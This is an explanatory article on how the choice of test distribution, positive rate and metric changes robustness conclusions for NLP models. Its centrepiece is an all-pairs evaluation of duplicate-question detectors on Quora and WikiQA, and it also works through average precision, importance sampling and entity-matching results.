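# How the choice of test distribution changes robustness conclusions for NLP models

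## What is a test distribution, and what does a robustness score measure?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. An NLP model is robust, roughly, if it keeps giving right answers when the text it receives changes. To measure this, researchers run the model on a test set, a collection of texts with known correct answers, that differs in some way from the data the model learned from. They can misspell words, write sentences whose meaning depends on a negation, take text from a new source, or test on every example they have instead of selecting some. The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

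Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, report an extreme case. They trained four language models (BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT) to recognise whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. On a test set in which 42% of the pairs were duplicates, the models scored between 73.0% and 80.2% on F1, a standard measure for this kind of task. The researchers then paired each test question with every other test question, without changing the text of any question. When they set the models to catch a fifth of the true duplicates, only 1.7% to 3.5% of the pairs the models flagged were duplicates, according to labels that the researchers had mostly inferred.

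### Robust to what?

A test distribution is the rule or process, explicit or not, that supplies the inputs of a test set. "Pick any two test questions at random" is an explicit rule. "Whatever a paid worker thinks of when we ask for a false caption" is a process too, though nobody could write it down. Call the distribution Q, an input x, its correct answer y and the model's answer f(x). Expected accuracy is then

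Acc(Q) = Pr( f(x) = y ), where (x, y) is a random draw from Q.

The percentage in a results table estimates this number from a finite sample. The estimate is usually good. For example, with 10,000 independent examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. A twenty-point difference between a model's scores on two large test sets is therefore too large to plausibly come from sampling error. The scores estimate different quantities because Q differs between the test sets.

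An in-distribution test uses held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) proposes a definition of robustness broad enough to cover most of the literature, namely the performance of a model trained on a distribution D when it is tested on a different distribution D′. The definition allows any D′ other than D, and a model that is robust on one may perform very badly on another, so a claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies D′.

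The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from AI systems in high-risk uses, but the article that imposes this requirement gives no metric or threshold. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that an assessor has to decide which aspect of performance must hold steady ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). They compare two medical image classifiers of the same general type. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, against deliberate attacks on the images, and trained the other, for tuberculosis, on X-rays from a Chinese hospital before testing it on American ones. Both tests assess robustness, but a hospital can't learn from either one about the danger that the other examined. Technical standards should eventually supply the detail, but the only international robustness standard that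 the EU had adopted when Tamponi and colleagues wrote describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could establish.

### How the scores work

Accuracy under Q gives every example the same weight and takes each as it comes. Tests with adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to make a model err while the correct answer stays the same, are stricter. Let B(x) be the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself: every version with one typing error, say, or with certain words swapped for synonyms. Robust accuracy is

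RobAcc(Q, B) = Pr( f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x) ).

Robust accuracy in this sense is an average of worst cases. Suppose a question has 100 permitted versions and the model answers 99 of them correctly. If the test picks a version at random, the question adds 0.99 to the expected total. Under robust accuracy it adds nothing, because the model failed on one version. A model can therefore have very low robust accuracy and still almost never fail on the variations people happen to produce. Wang and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for the plain average under D′, so the term can refer to quite different measures in different papers.

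Trying every permitted version is usually impractical, so researchers use an algorithm to search for one that makes the model err. They often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked examples on which the search succeeds, and the number of times the search queried the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, class this as evaluation by a method, whereas most other tests are fixed datasets. When the search runs afresh against each model, two models under the same attack may be tested on different inputs, which matters when comparing their scores.

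A stress test concentrates on one phenomenon, such as negation. If A is the set of inputs that contain it, the score is

Acc(Q | A) = Pr( f(x) = y, given that x is in A ).

Overall accuracy can be high even when a model fails completely on A. If 2% of the inputs contain a negation, and a model gets all of those wrong and 90% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is still 88.2%. Authors often write their stress examples from scratch rather than selecting them from Q. The score then measures accuracy on a new distribution, and it doesn't measure how often the phenomenon occurs in ordinary text.

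For pairwise tasks, where the input is two texts and the answer is whether a relation holds between them, a model typically produces a score S(x) and answers "yes" when S(x) reaches a threshold γ. Two numbers describe the result:

Recall = Pr( S(x) ≥ γ, given y = "yes" )

Precision = Pr( y = "yes", given S(x) ≥ γ ).

Recall is the share of true positives that the model finds, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low. All three depend on γ. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence by lowering the threshold step by step and adding up

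AP = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ and Rᵢ are precision and recall at the i-th threshold. For instance, if a model ranks five pairs and the two real duplicates come first and fourth, recall rises by a half at the first pair, where precision is 1, and by another half at the fourth, where precision is 2/4. AP is 0.75. Precision at 20% recall, the measure in the Quora case, reads a single point off the same curve.

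Accuracy is a poor measure when positives are rare. Mussmann and colleagues point out that if one pair in 10,000 is a duplicate, a detector with 50% precision has an accuracy of 99.99%. A program that answers "no" to every pair, and so finds no duplicates, has the same accuracy.

### Five datasets and how people made them

Quora created Quora Question Pairs (QQP) because its users keep posting questions that others have already asked. *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives as a duplicate pair "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a wordier version that opens with "If I had to choose between learning Java and Python". The technical publisher Packt counts 404,351 pairs, of which 149,306 are duplicates. According to Quora's release note, reproduced on the data site Baselight, the original sample had far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so Quora added negatives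 to balance the data, some of them pairs of "related questions". Many of the negatives are therefore hard negatives, ones that a model is likely to mistake for positives. For example, a version of the data on the dataset site Hugging Face lists "Why is OnePlus One so good?" and "Should I root my OnePlus One?" as negatives for "What is OnePlus One?". Quora also warns in the release note that the questions do not represent what people ask on its site.

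WikiQA tests whether a system can find a sentence that answers a question. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015), in *WIKIQA*, took queries from Bing's search logs, kept question-like ones that at least five users had issued and that had led to clicks on Wikipedia, and paired each with every sentence in the summary of the linked page. For "Who wrote second Corinthians?", the correct sentence names Paul the Apostle and Timothy. Crowdworkers marked 1,473 of the 29,258 sentences as answers, about 5%, and 1,805 of the 3,047 questions have no correct sentence. Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid a flaw in an older dataset, QASENT, which included only candidate sentences that shared a content word with the question. WikiQA doesn't balance right and wrong answers, but it is still selective, because nearly all its wrong answers come from a page on the right subject.

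The next two datasets concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) must be true, might be true or must be false given another (the premise). The labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. To build the Stanford corpus, SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowdworkers a photo caption without the photo and asked for one new caption of each kind, "forcing the data to be balanced among these classes" (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The method produced 570,152 pairs at a time when the standard hand-labelled sets had fewer than a thousand examples each. The captions also gave the two writers a single scene to describe, which matters because "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat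 sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat.

Captions are a narrow kind of English, however, with little about time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which uses nearly the same procedure but draws its premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. In one example, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The label is neutral, though one annotator chose entailment. Five genres appear in the training data, and the other five only in the development and test data. Researchers still use both corpora. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluates large language models on them.

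SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a reading test. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia and had crowdworkers write up to five questions on each paragraph, 107,785 in all. The answer is always a stretch of the paragraph, which makes marking easier than for free-form answers. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". F1 on SQuAD measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer, so it is not the same measure as the F1 of the Quora detectors. The workers had the answer in front of them when they wrote each question, unlike most people who ask questions.

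Dataset builders had a practical reason to select examples this way. Mussmann and colleagues calculate that if one pair in 10,000 is positive, an annotator who labels random pairs will read about 10,000 of them for each positive. To build a dataset of useful size, somebody has to choose the examples or ask workers to write them.

### How two test distributions can differ

The inputs may change in source, topic, style or period. When this happens without anyone altering the texts, it is a natural distribution shift, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from the synthetic shifts that perturbations create. Even among natural shifts, conclusions about robustness depend on the choice of test. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, then one of the best inference models, on MNLI. It scored 72.3% on genres it had seen in training and 72.1% on genres it had not, which looks like robustness to new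 sources. But it scored only 60.7% on SNLI's captions. The same architecture reached 86.7% on those captions after training on SNLI, so they are not hard in themselves. The three labels are about equally common in both corpora, so label frequencies cannot explain the gap either.

The positive rate π, the share of examples whose correct answer is "yes", can also move while the positives and negatives stay of the same kind. Write R for recall and φ for the false positive rate, the share of negatives that the model wrongly accepts. Then

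Precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)φ ).

A detector with 80% recall that wrongly flags 1% of negatives has a precision of 98.8% when half the test examples are positive (π = 0.5). With the same error rates on each class, its precision falls to 0.8% when one example in 10,000 is positive (π = 0.0001).

Finally, the test-maker decides which kinds of negatives to include. If a share wₖ of the negatives is of kind k, and the model accepts a fraction φₖ of that kind, then φ = Σₖ wₖφₖ. The same model can therefore have very different values of φ at the same π on a test set full of related questions and on one full of unrelated questions. Li and colleagues distinguish shifts in the distribution of inputs from shifts in the distribution of labels. Under their distinction, a new mix of negatives is an input shift, like a move from captions to telephone calls, but it deserves separate treatment because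 the test-maker can change the mix without adding any new sentences.

The choice of candidates may even change which model scores higher. Yang and colleagues scored systems by mean average precision, the average of AP over all questions. On QASENT, where every candidate shares a word with the question, counting shared words scored 0.592 and a convolutional neural network scored 0.559. On WikiQA, the network scored higher, 0.619 to 0.489. The two sets also contain different questions, so the rule for choosing candidates may not fully explain the reversal.

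In the Quora case the questions stayed fixed, but π and the mix of negatives changed together. The measure also changed, from F1 (80%) to precision at 20% recall (3%). These two numbers are not enough to tell how much of the fall is arithmetic and how much is a failure to recognise unrelated questions.

Mussmann and colleagues argue for testing on all pairs in general because the examples are realistic and natural, unlike adversarial perturbations, and diverse, unlike hand-crafted tests of one phenomenon. They also consider the test fair, because a developer can obtain labels for any training pair, whereas success on text from an unseen domain may be statistically impossible. However, "natural" describes the individual questions better than the pairs, because real people wrote the questions but hardly anyone ever wondered whether two random ones meant the same thing.

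## Why does a good paraphrase detector fail when it must search all pairs?

A paraphrase detector decides whether two texts mean the same thing. To find every duplicate in a collection of questions, it has to consider every pair, and nearly all pairs are unrelated. Even if it wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of the unrelated pairs, these false positives can outnumber the real duplicates in its results.

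### The arithmetic of rare duplicates

With a positive rate π, recall R and false positive rate φ, correct flags make up a share πR of all pairs and false alarms a share (1 − π)φ, which gives the formula for precision from the previous section:

Precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)φ ).

When duplicates are very rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so the detector raises about πR/φ correct flags for every wrong one. If duplicates become ten times rarer, the false positive rate φ must fall tenfold to keep precision the same.

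The Quora test set that Mussmann and colleagues built contains 43,413 duplicates in 8.5 billion pairs, or about one in 190,000. The best of their four models reached 3.5% precision at 20% recall. This means it found a fifth of the duplicates, about 8,700, but also flagged roughly 240,000 pairs that were not duplicates. The set contains almost 8.5 billion non-duplicates, so the model wrongly flagged only 28 in every million of them.

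To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the model could make at most 8,700 false positives, one for each duplicate it finds. That is about one per million negatives. To reach 90% precision, it could make fewer than 1,000, or about one per nine million negatives.

An ordinary test set is too small to measure error rates this low. Suppose a test had 60,000 negatives, all random pairs. A model that errs on 28 negatives in a million would make 1.7 errors on average, and a model that errs on one in a million would make 0.06. Both would often get a perfect score on the negatives, though in the full search the first has a precision of 3.5% and the second has 50%.

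### Building a test from every pair

Mussmann and colleagues divided the questions in QQP into groups for training, development (choosing settings and checking results) and testing. They kept any two questions that Quora had paired in the same group. They then formed every pair of distinct questions within each group. The test group has about 130,000 questions, which form 8.5 billion pairs.

Nobody can label 8.5 billion pairs by hand, so the researchers inferred the missing labels. If Quora's data marks question A as a duplicate of B, and B as a duplicate of C, they counted A and C as duplicates too. This raised the number of duplicate pairs in the whole dataset from 149,263 to 228,548. They counted every other pair as a non-duplicate, including pairs nobody had looked at.

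The all-pairs version of WikiQA keeps the original split of the questions and pairs each question with every sentence in the dataset, including sentences from articles on other subjects. Any pair that the original annotators had not marked as a correct answer counts as a negative. The test set has 293 positives in about 17 million pairs, or one in 57,000. Each sentence is preceded by the title of its source article, to give the model the sentence's topic.

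The all-pairs design also removes a shortcut. Earlier research found that the number of times a question appears in QQP helps predict the label. In the all-pairs design, every question appears in the same number of pairs, so its frequency no longer helps.

For comparison, the researchers kept a balanced Quora test set with the same 43,413 duplicates and 60,575 "stated negatives", pairs that Quora had labelled as different. They trained the models on the same two kinds of pairs, 124,625 duplicates and 132,796 stated negatives. Each model took the two texts as one input, joined by a separator. The researchers chose the training length that gave RoBERTa its best all-pairs score on the development data, so they didn't tune the models to favour the balanced test over the all-pairs test.

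### What the four models scored

Each figure below averages three training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The models scored as follows on Quora.

| Model | Accuracy, balanced | F1, balanced | Precision at 20% recall, all pairs | AP, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 84.4% | 80.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 83.0% | 77.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| BERT | 82.5% | 77.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
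| ALBERT | 79.6% | 73.0% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

The balanced scores may look low, because systems on the public leaderboard of GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes QQP, had accuracies in the low nineties. Mussmann and colleagues trained on fewer pairs, used a slightly more balanced test set and never let a question, or a group of duplicates, appear in both training and test data. When they used GLUE's own split, their RoBERTa reached 91.5%. Splitting the same dataset differently, together with the smaller changes, therefore lowered accuracy by seven points, even before any testing on unrelated pairs.

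Most researchers who use WikiQA's original candidates report mean average precision over "clean" questions, which have at least one right and one wrong candidate sentence. The other score, F1 over all questions, is harder to do well on because it includes questions that the linked article doesn't answer.

| Model | Mean AP, clean questions | F1, all questions | Precision at 20% recall, all pairs | AP, all pairs |
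|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 53.6% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| XLNet | 80.5% | 46.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| BERT | 79.9% | 45.9% | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| ALBERT | 78.2% | 41.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

RoBERTa scored 84.6%, higher than any earlier published result that didn't use extra question-answering data. Including unanswerable questions already made its score much lower, and when it had to search all pairs, more than 96% of the sentences it flagged at 20% recall were wrong.

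The order of the models also changes. On Quora, ALBERT comes last on the balanced test but first on all pairs when measured by precision at 20% recall, while RoBERTa drops from first to third. The new order is weak evidence about which model is better, because the all-pairs precisions are within two points of each other, each is based on three runs, and AP puts BERT first and ALBERT third. Runs of the same model may well differ by more than the models do. BERT's best run had a precision of 8.2% on the development data, while its average on the test data was 3.0%. Duplicates are slightly more common in the development data, but by the formula above, adjusting for this would only lower 8.2% to about 6%. On WikiQA, 20% recall means finding only 59 correct sentences, so chance probably has a large effect there too.

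Some of BERT's false positives pair questions that have little in common. It confidently matched "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?", and a question about what the world will be like in the year 10,000 with one about India's new 2,000-rupee notes and black money. Other mistakes are easier to understand, such as pairing a question about learning machine learning without coding knowledge with "How do I learn Natural Language Processing?". On WikiQA, the model accepted a sentence about glacier caves as the answer to "where does limestone form?", and one about the almonds and apricot pits in amaretto as the answer to "what is gravy made of?". The researchers observed that the models often accept a sentence that mentions something of the same type as the answer, such as an ingredient, even if the sentence is about something else.

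### Why the score fell

Besides the changes in measure, positive rate and kind of negatives, a fourth possible cause is that the models had never seen unrelated pairs in training.

The switch from F1 to precision at 20% recall explains very little of the low score. Precision at 20% recall covers only the fifth of the duplicates that the model is surest about, where precision is normally highest, so on the same test set it would probably have been higher than F1.

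Precision depends heavily on the share of pairs that are duplicates. At 20% recall, ALBERT wrongly flags 28 of every million non-duplicate pairs. On a test set where 42% of the pairs were duplicates, that error rate would give a precision of 99.98%. It becomes a problem only when there are 190,000 pairs for every duplicate.

However, unrelated pairs are much easier for these models to classify than related ones. RoBERTa's accuracy and F1 on the balanced test imply that it found about 76% of the duplicates and wrongly accepted about 9% of the stated negatives. If it had accepted 9% of all the negatives in the full search, only about one in 23,000 of the pairs it flagged would have been duplicates. It did far better than that, but this doesn't explain why the models failed to reject even more pairs on topics as different as rupee notes and the distant future.

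An experiment with different training data answers part of this. Mussmann and colleagues trained BERT on a random sample of duplicates and a random sample of all the negatives, most of which were unrelated pairs, and gave it the same all-pairs test. Precision at 20% recall rose from 3.0% to 29.0%, and AP from 2.4% to 16.4%. In terms of the formula, errors fell from about 33 per million negatives to 2.5. The test, the measure and the positive rate were the same for both versions, so the training data must account for the improvement. The extra precision didn't come from more duplicates either, because the new training set had about 88,000 of them and the old one about 125,000. BERT had learned to separate duplicates from questions on similar topics, and nothing in that training had taught it what to do when the topics had nothing in common. (The random sample is not a practical recipe, since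 it requires knowing all the duplicates in advance.)

A model's design also affects how well it performs without random pairs in its training data. The researchers built a second detector, CosineBERT, which turns each question separately into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then bases its answer on how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Trained on the original Quora data, which has no random pairs, CosineBERT reached 29.3% precision at 20% recall and an AP of 15.4%, about as good as BERT trained with the random negatives. The researchers suggest that comparing embeddings helps a model generalise to unrelated questions. It gave no such benefit on WikiQA, where CosineBERT's AP was 2.2% and BERT's was 2.4%, so it is hard to predict which designs will perform well without random pairs.

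None of these changes abolishes the arithmetic. Even with 2.5 errors per million, 71% of the flags at 20% recall are wrong.

### Counting errors without checking every pair

To compute precision, the researchers needed to know how many of the 8.5 billion pairs each model wrongly flags. They could easily count the true positives by running the model on the 43,413 duplicates, but running it on all the negatives was too slow, since one pass would take more than three months at a thousand pairs a second.

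The obvious solution is to test a random sample of the negatives and scale up. Mussmann and colleagues show why this fails with an example. Suppose there are ten billion negatives and the model wrongly flags one in a million, so that the true number of false positives is 10,000. The researcher samples a million negatives. The probability that the sample contains no false positive at all is

(1 − 1/10⁶)^(10⁶) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

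and in that case the estimate is zero. There is another 37% chance of exactly one false positive, which scales up to the correct answer, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives an estimate at least twice too high. If the model also found 10,000 true duplicates, its estimated precision would be 100%, 50%, or 33% and below, depending entirely on the draw. The method is unbiased, since the errors cancel out over many repetitions, but someone who samples once learns almost nothing.

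The researchers' solution was to look hardest where mistakes are likely. They used BERT's embeddings, taken before any training on the task, to find pairs of test questions that look alike. In the Quora test set there are 12.8 million such "nearby" negatives, about 0.15% of the total. The model scores all of them. For the rest, the researchers drew a uniform random sample and scaled up. With S(x) for the model's score and γ for the threshold, the estimate is

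FP = (number of nearby negatives with S(x) > γ) + (w/m) × (number of sampled negatives with S(x) > γ),

where w is the number of negatives outside the nearby group and m is the size of the sample. The count of nearby mistakes is exact, so only the scaled-up part can be off by chance. If the model makes most of its mistakes on similar-looking questions, that part is small and the estimate is stable. If a model often flags unrelated pairs, more of the total rests on the sample.

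This is a form of importance sampling, which draws some examples more often than they occur and gives them less weight to compensate. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed a more general version for cases where human labels are the main expense. They first show how quickly random labelling becomes impractical as positives become rarer. The variance of an accuracy estimate from N random examples is A(1 − A)/N, where A is the true accuracy, and it doesn't depend on how rare the positives are. For recall, the variance is R(1 − R)/(Nπ), where R is the true recall and π is the fraction of examples that are positive, because recall depends only on the positives. Measuring a recall of 50% with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 positives, which means labelling 19 million pairs if one pair in 190,000 is positive.

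Their method works in rounds:

1. Choose a measure, such as precision or F1, and a starting rule q that gives each unlabelled example a probability of selection.
2. Draw a batch of examples according to q and ask annotators to label them.
3. Give each drawn example x the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the real test distribution. An example that q selects ten times too often counts for a tenth.
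4. Use the labels so far to predict which labels would reduce the uncertainty most, and change q accordingly.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then compute the measure from the weighted examples.

The estimate of precision, for instance, is the total weight of the correct flags divided by the total weight of all flags. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that under general conditions the estimate converges on the true value even though q keeps changing. In their experiments, the method matched or beat four alternatives in six of seven cases. Mussmann and colleagues' estimator fixes its sampling rule at the start, so it can't adapt if a model makes its mistakes in unexpected places. But Mussmann and colleagues had already imputed all the labels, so their main obstacle was computing time.

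### Errors in the imputed labels

Imputed labels are sometimes wrong. If two Quora users asked the same thing but Quora never paired their questions, a correct match counts as a false positive. To see how much this mattered, Mussmann and colleagues examined apparent false positives by hand for three detectors, all at 20% recall on the development data. Two were trained on Quora's original pairs, and the third on pairs selected by active learning, which repeatedly requests labels for the pairs a model is least sure about.

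| Detector | Precision, imputed labels | Precision after hand check | Real errors among nearby pairs checked | Real errors among random pairs checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original pairs | 8.2% | 9.5% | 72% of 50 | 92% of 50 |
| CosineBERT, original pairs | 28.4% | 41.4% | 36% of 50 | 8 of 12 |
| CosineBERT, active learning | 55.1% | 79.3% | 32% of 50 | none to check |

The researchers corrected the figures by multiplying the estimated number of false positives in each group by the share that turned out to be real false positives. This hardly changes the figures for BERT, because its low precision comes from its own mistakes.

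The correction is large for the better detectors, because missing labels account for a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as it makes fewer real ones. The published percentages imply that the detector trained with active learning had about 9,900 apparent false positives, of which some 6,700 were probably real duplicates. If it had still found those duplicates but made no real mistakes, the imputed labels would have given it a precision of only 64%. Imputed labels therefore limit the precision a model can score and shrink the measured differences between good models. They are adequate for showing that a precision of 3% is terrible, but much less adequate for ranking models that do well.

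BERT's correction from 8.2% to 9.5% is only possible if roughly two thirds of its apparent false positives lay outside the nearby group. Since 92% of the ones the researchers checked there were real errors, most of BERT's mistakes must have involved questions that the embedding model did not place close together. This fits the explanation that BERT had never learned to reject unrelated pairs.

The checks are small, though. With 50 pairs, a share of 36% has a standard error of almost seven points. For CosineBERT with the original data, the 12 apparent errors in the random sample represent roughly 20,000 in the full set, so a few more or fewer would have changed its precision noticeably. Recall is also uncertain, because it counts only the duplicates labelled in the dataset. If the unlabelled ones are harder to find, true recall is lower.

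### Is average precision a fair measure?

One could argue that AP was bound to fall sharply, because a detector that scores pairs at random has an AP of about π, the share of pairs that are paraphrases. That share is 42% on the balanced Quora set and 0.0005% on all pairs. BERT's AP of 2.4% on all pairs is more than 4,000 times the chance level, so by this measure the model has learned a great deal.

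McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, state precisely how the positive rate enters. They compare the area under the precision-recall curve, which is AP, with AUROC, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, φ(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and F(t) the share of all examples that score above t. Then

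AUROC = 1 − E[ φ(t) ]

AP = 1 − (1 − π) E[ φ(t) / F(t) ],

where E is the average over the positives. AUROC doesn't contain π, so adding more negatives of the same kind leaves it unchanged. AP contains π directly and again inside F(t), which counts positives and negatives together. Even the three parts of the Quora data differ in this respect: duplicates are one in 300,000 pairs in the training part, one in 150,000 in the development part and one in 190,000 in the test part. The same detector would get a different AP on each, even if its error rates never changed.

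The difference between a balanced score and an all-pairs AP should therefore not be interpreted as a loss of robustness. Comparing models on the same all-pairs set is still legitimate, because π is the same for all of them.

McDermott and colleagues reject the common belief that AP is generally the better measure when positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make the claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the real difference between the two measures is how they weight mistakes. Swapping a negative with the positive directly below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AP more near the top.

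Tuning a model for average precision (AP) can be unfair when the data contain several groups. In a simulation of two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%, improving a model's AP mostly helped the group with more positives, and in one version the ranking within the other group got worse. The effect was milder in real datasets. By the same logic, a duplicate detector tuned for AP might improve most on popular topics, where duplicates are plentiful, and little on obscure ones.

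However, someone searching for duplicates cares most about the top of the ranking. A moderator reviewing a list of suggested merges has to read through the false ones, and their number depends on the positive rate even if the metric doesn't. AUROC can be high even when almost all the suggestions are false. For example, if every duplicate scores above 99% of the negatives and below the other 1%, AUROC is 0.99, but in a list long enough to contain all the duplicates, only about one entry in 1,900 is real. McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend AP for information retrieval where false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not at stake. Their argument is a good reason not to treat AP as a general measure of how much a model has learned, but it doesn't count against using AP to evaluate a search.

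A stronger reservation is that AP over all pairs measures performance on only one kind of search. It puts all 8.5 billion pairs in a single ranking, as a site would if it wanted to clean up its whole archive. A person who types a new question sees a ranking for that question alone, so it doesn't matter to them whether scores are comparable between questions. Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation*, part of the documentation of a software library for text embeddings, includes a small test of this kind. For 50 Quora questions and a collection of 5,046 candidates, an embedding model ranked a real duplicate first 92% of the time. The test is much easier than a full search, because every question had a duplicate to find and about one pair in 3,600 was positive. But it suggests that a detector with mediocre precision over all pairs could still serve individual users well.

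### Results for newer models

The four models in the Quora experiment date from 2020 or earlier, and embedding models have since done far better at finding duplicates among all pairs. Sentence Transformers reports results for one of them, all-mpnet-base-v2, on a version of the Quora data built for this task. The evaluation program compares all the questions, keeps the most similar pairs and checks them against the known duplicates. The model's AP was 56.5%, and at its best threshold it found 59% of the duplicates with a precision of 53%. Two fine-tuned embedding models published on Hugging Face have APs of 53.4% and 53.5% on what appears to be the same test.

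These numbers are not strictly comparable with those of 2020, since the questions are divided differently and the program discards low-scoring pairs. It is also unclear from the documentation whether the model had seen Quora's questions in training. Still, the gap between 56.5% and 2.4% is too large for these details alone to explain. On 1,000 labelled pairs, the same model had an accuracy of 81.6%, no better than BERT and its contemporaries on the balanced test, so accuracy on labelled pairs alone would have hidden nearly all of the progress. The documentation's example also suggests that the choice of measure matters little here, because F1 and AP are within a point of each other on both tests.

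Part of the improvement may come from how people now train embedding models. Sentence Transformers' *Quora Duplicate Questions* describes a method that needs only pairs of duplicates. The model learns to pick out each question's true partner from all the other questions in a large batch, in this case 350 pairs. The other questions serve as negatives, on the assumption that two random questions are rarely duplicates. This supplies the unrelated pairs that Quora's dataset lacks. The library's developers warn that a model trained this way is not so good at classifying single pairs. For that task they recommend a method that uses labelled negatives, and they show how to combine the two.

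Nobody seems to have published an all-pairs score for a large language model on these questions. A newer benchmark, *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), includes four test sets that contain no paraphrases, so any "yes" is an error. Together they have 24,836 pairs. Even if a model made no mistakes on them, and even if the pairs were random draws from a real search, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it errs on fewer than about one negative in 8,000. To reach 50% precision at 20% recall, the Quora search requires an error rate of about one negative in a million.

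In practice, a large language model rarely compares all pairs, because their number grows with the square of the number of texts. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a system that generates questions and answers for grading written reports, has to merge duplicates such as "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?". A small embedding model first selects the pairs whose embeddings are very similar, and a large language model then judges only those. Sentence Transformers likewise recommends filtering candidates with an embedding model before using a model that reads both texts together, as BERT did in the Quora experiment.

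When a filter passes candidate pairs to a judge, their error rates multiply. If the filter lets through one negative in 10,000 and the judge wrongly accepts one in 100 of those, the system wrongly accepts one negative in a million. An all-pairs test suits the filter well because the filter must search all pairs. The judge receives only pairs that already look alike, so Quora's original test set, with its many related questions, may be a more realistic test for it.

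## Where else do rare positives change the verdict on a model?

The arithmetic behind the Quora result applies to any system that looks for a few items among many, such as a program that merges product catalogues, a search engine or a filter for dangerous messages. How rare the positives are for a given model depends on what earlier stages of the system have already removed. The result itself could be peculiar to Quora's dataset, which has quirks, above all the lack of unrelated pairs.

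### Matching database records

Entity matching means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, as "iPhone 13 Pro, CA" and "apple, iphone, 13 pro" do. By 2022 the best systems scored above 90% F1 on most standard test sets, which had 3 to 20 non-matching pairs for every matching pair. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Bridging the Gap between Reality and Ideality of Entity Matching* that these scores were far too optimistic. They built new tests from 126,277 records of 10,000 products on a Chinese shopping site. They trained DeepMatcher, a neural network from 2018, and Ditto, a newer system based on a pretrained language model, on pairs from 250 of the products.

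The tests differ in how much the systems had already seen. In the easiest, both records had appeared in training. In the hardest, the "open" test, both came from 100 products that the training data left out. The researchers ran each test with 3 mismatches per match and again with 100, and got these F1 scores:

| Records in the test | Ditto, 1:3 | Ditto, 1:100 | DeepMatcher, 1:3 | DeepMatcher, 1:100 |
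|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in training | 93.1% | 38.5% | 78.5% | 16.4% |
| One seen, one new | 88.3% | 32.7% | 70.2% | 13.3% |
| Both new, products seen | 84.0% | 28.6% | 65.2% | 11.9% |
| Both new, products new (open) | 67.8% | 14.5% | 53.1% | 7.0% |

The 14.52% that the paper highlights is Ditto's score on the open test with all product categories together. On shoes alone, it scored 10.1%. F1 fell steadily as the researchers added mismatches to the tests, and changing the ratio of matches to mismatches in the training data as well didn't solve the problem.

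Most of the fall from 1:3 to 1:100 may be pure arithmetic. With k mismatches per match, recall R and false positive rate φ,

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + kφ).

Ditto's two scores on the open test give two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives a recall of about 62% and a false positive rate of about 6.9%. For records seen in training, the same calculation gives 95% and 3.0%. Both calculations assume that the same trained model, at the same threshold, was tested on the same kind of mismatches at both ratios. If so, Ditto didn't get worse at telling products apart when the ratio changed. It did get worse when the products were new, missing far more matches and more than doubling its false positive rate.

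The ratio also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Adding product photos to the text raised F1 on familiar records from 93.1% to 96.9% at 1:3, which a developer might not consider worth the trouble. At 1:100, it raised F1 from 38.5% to 76.7%. By the same calculation, the photos cut the false positive rate from 3.0% to about 0.5%, which matters much more when there are 100 mismatches for every match.

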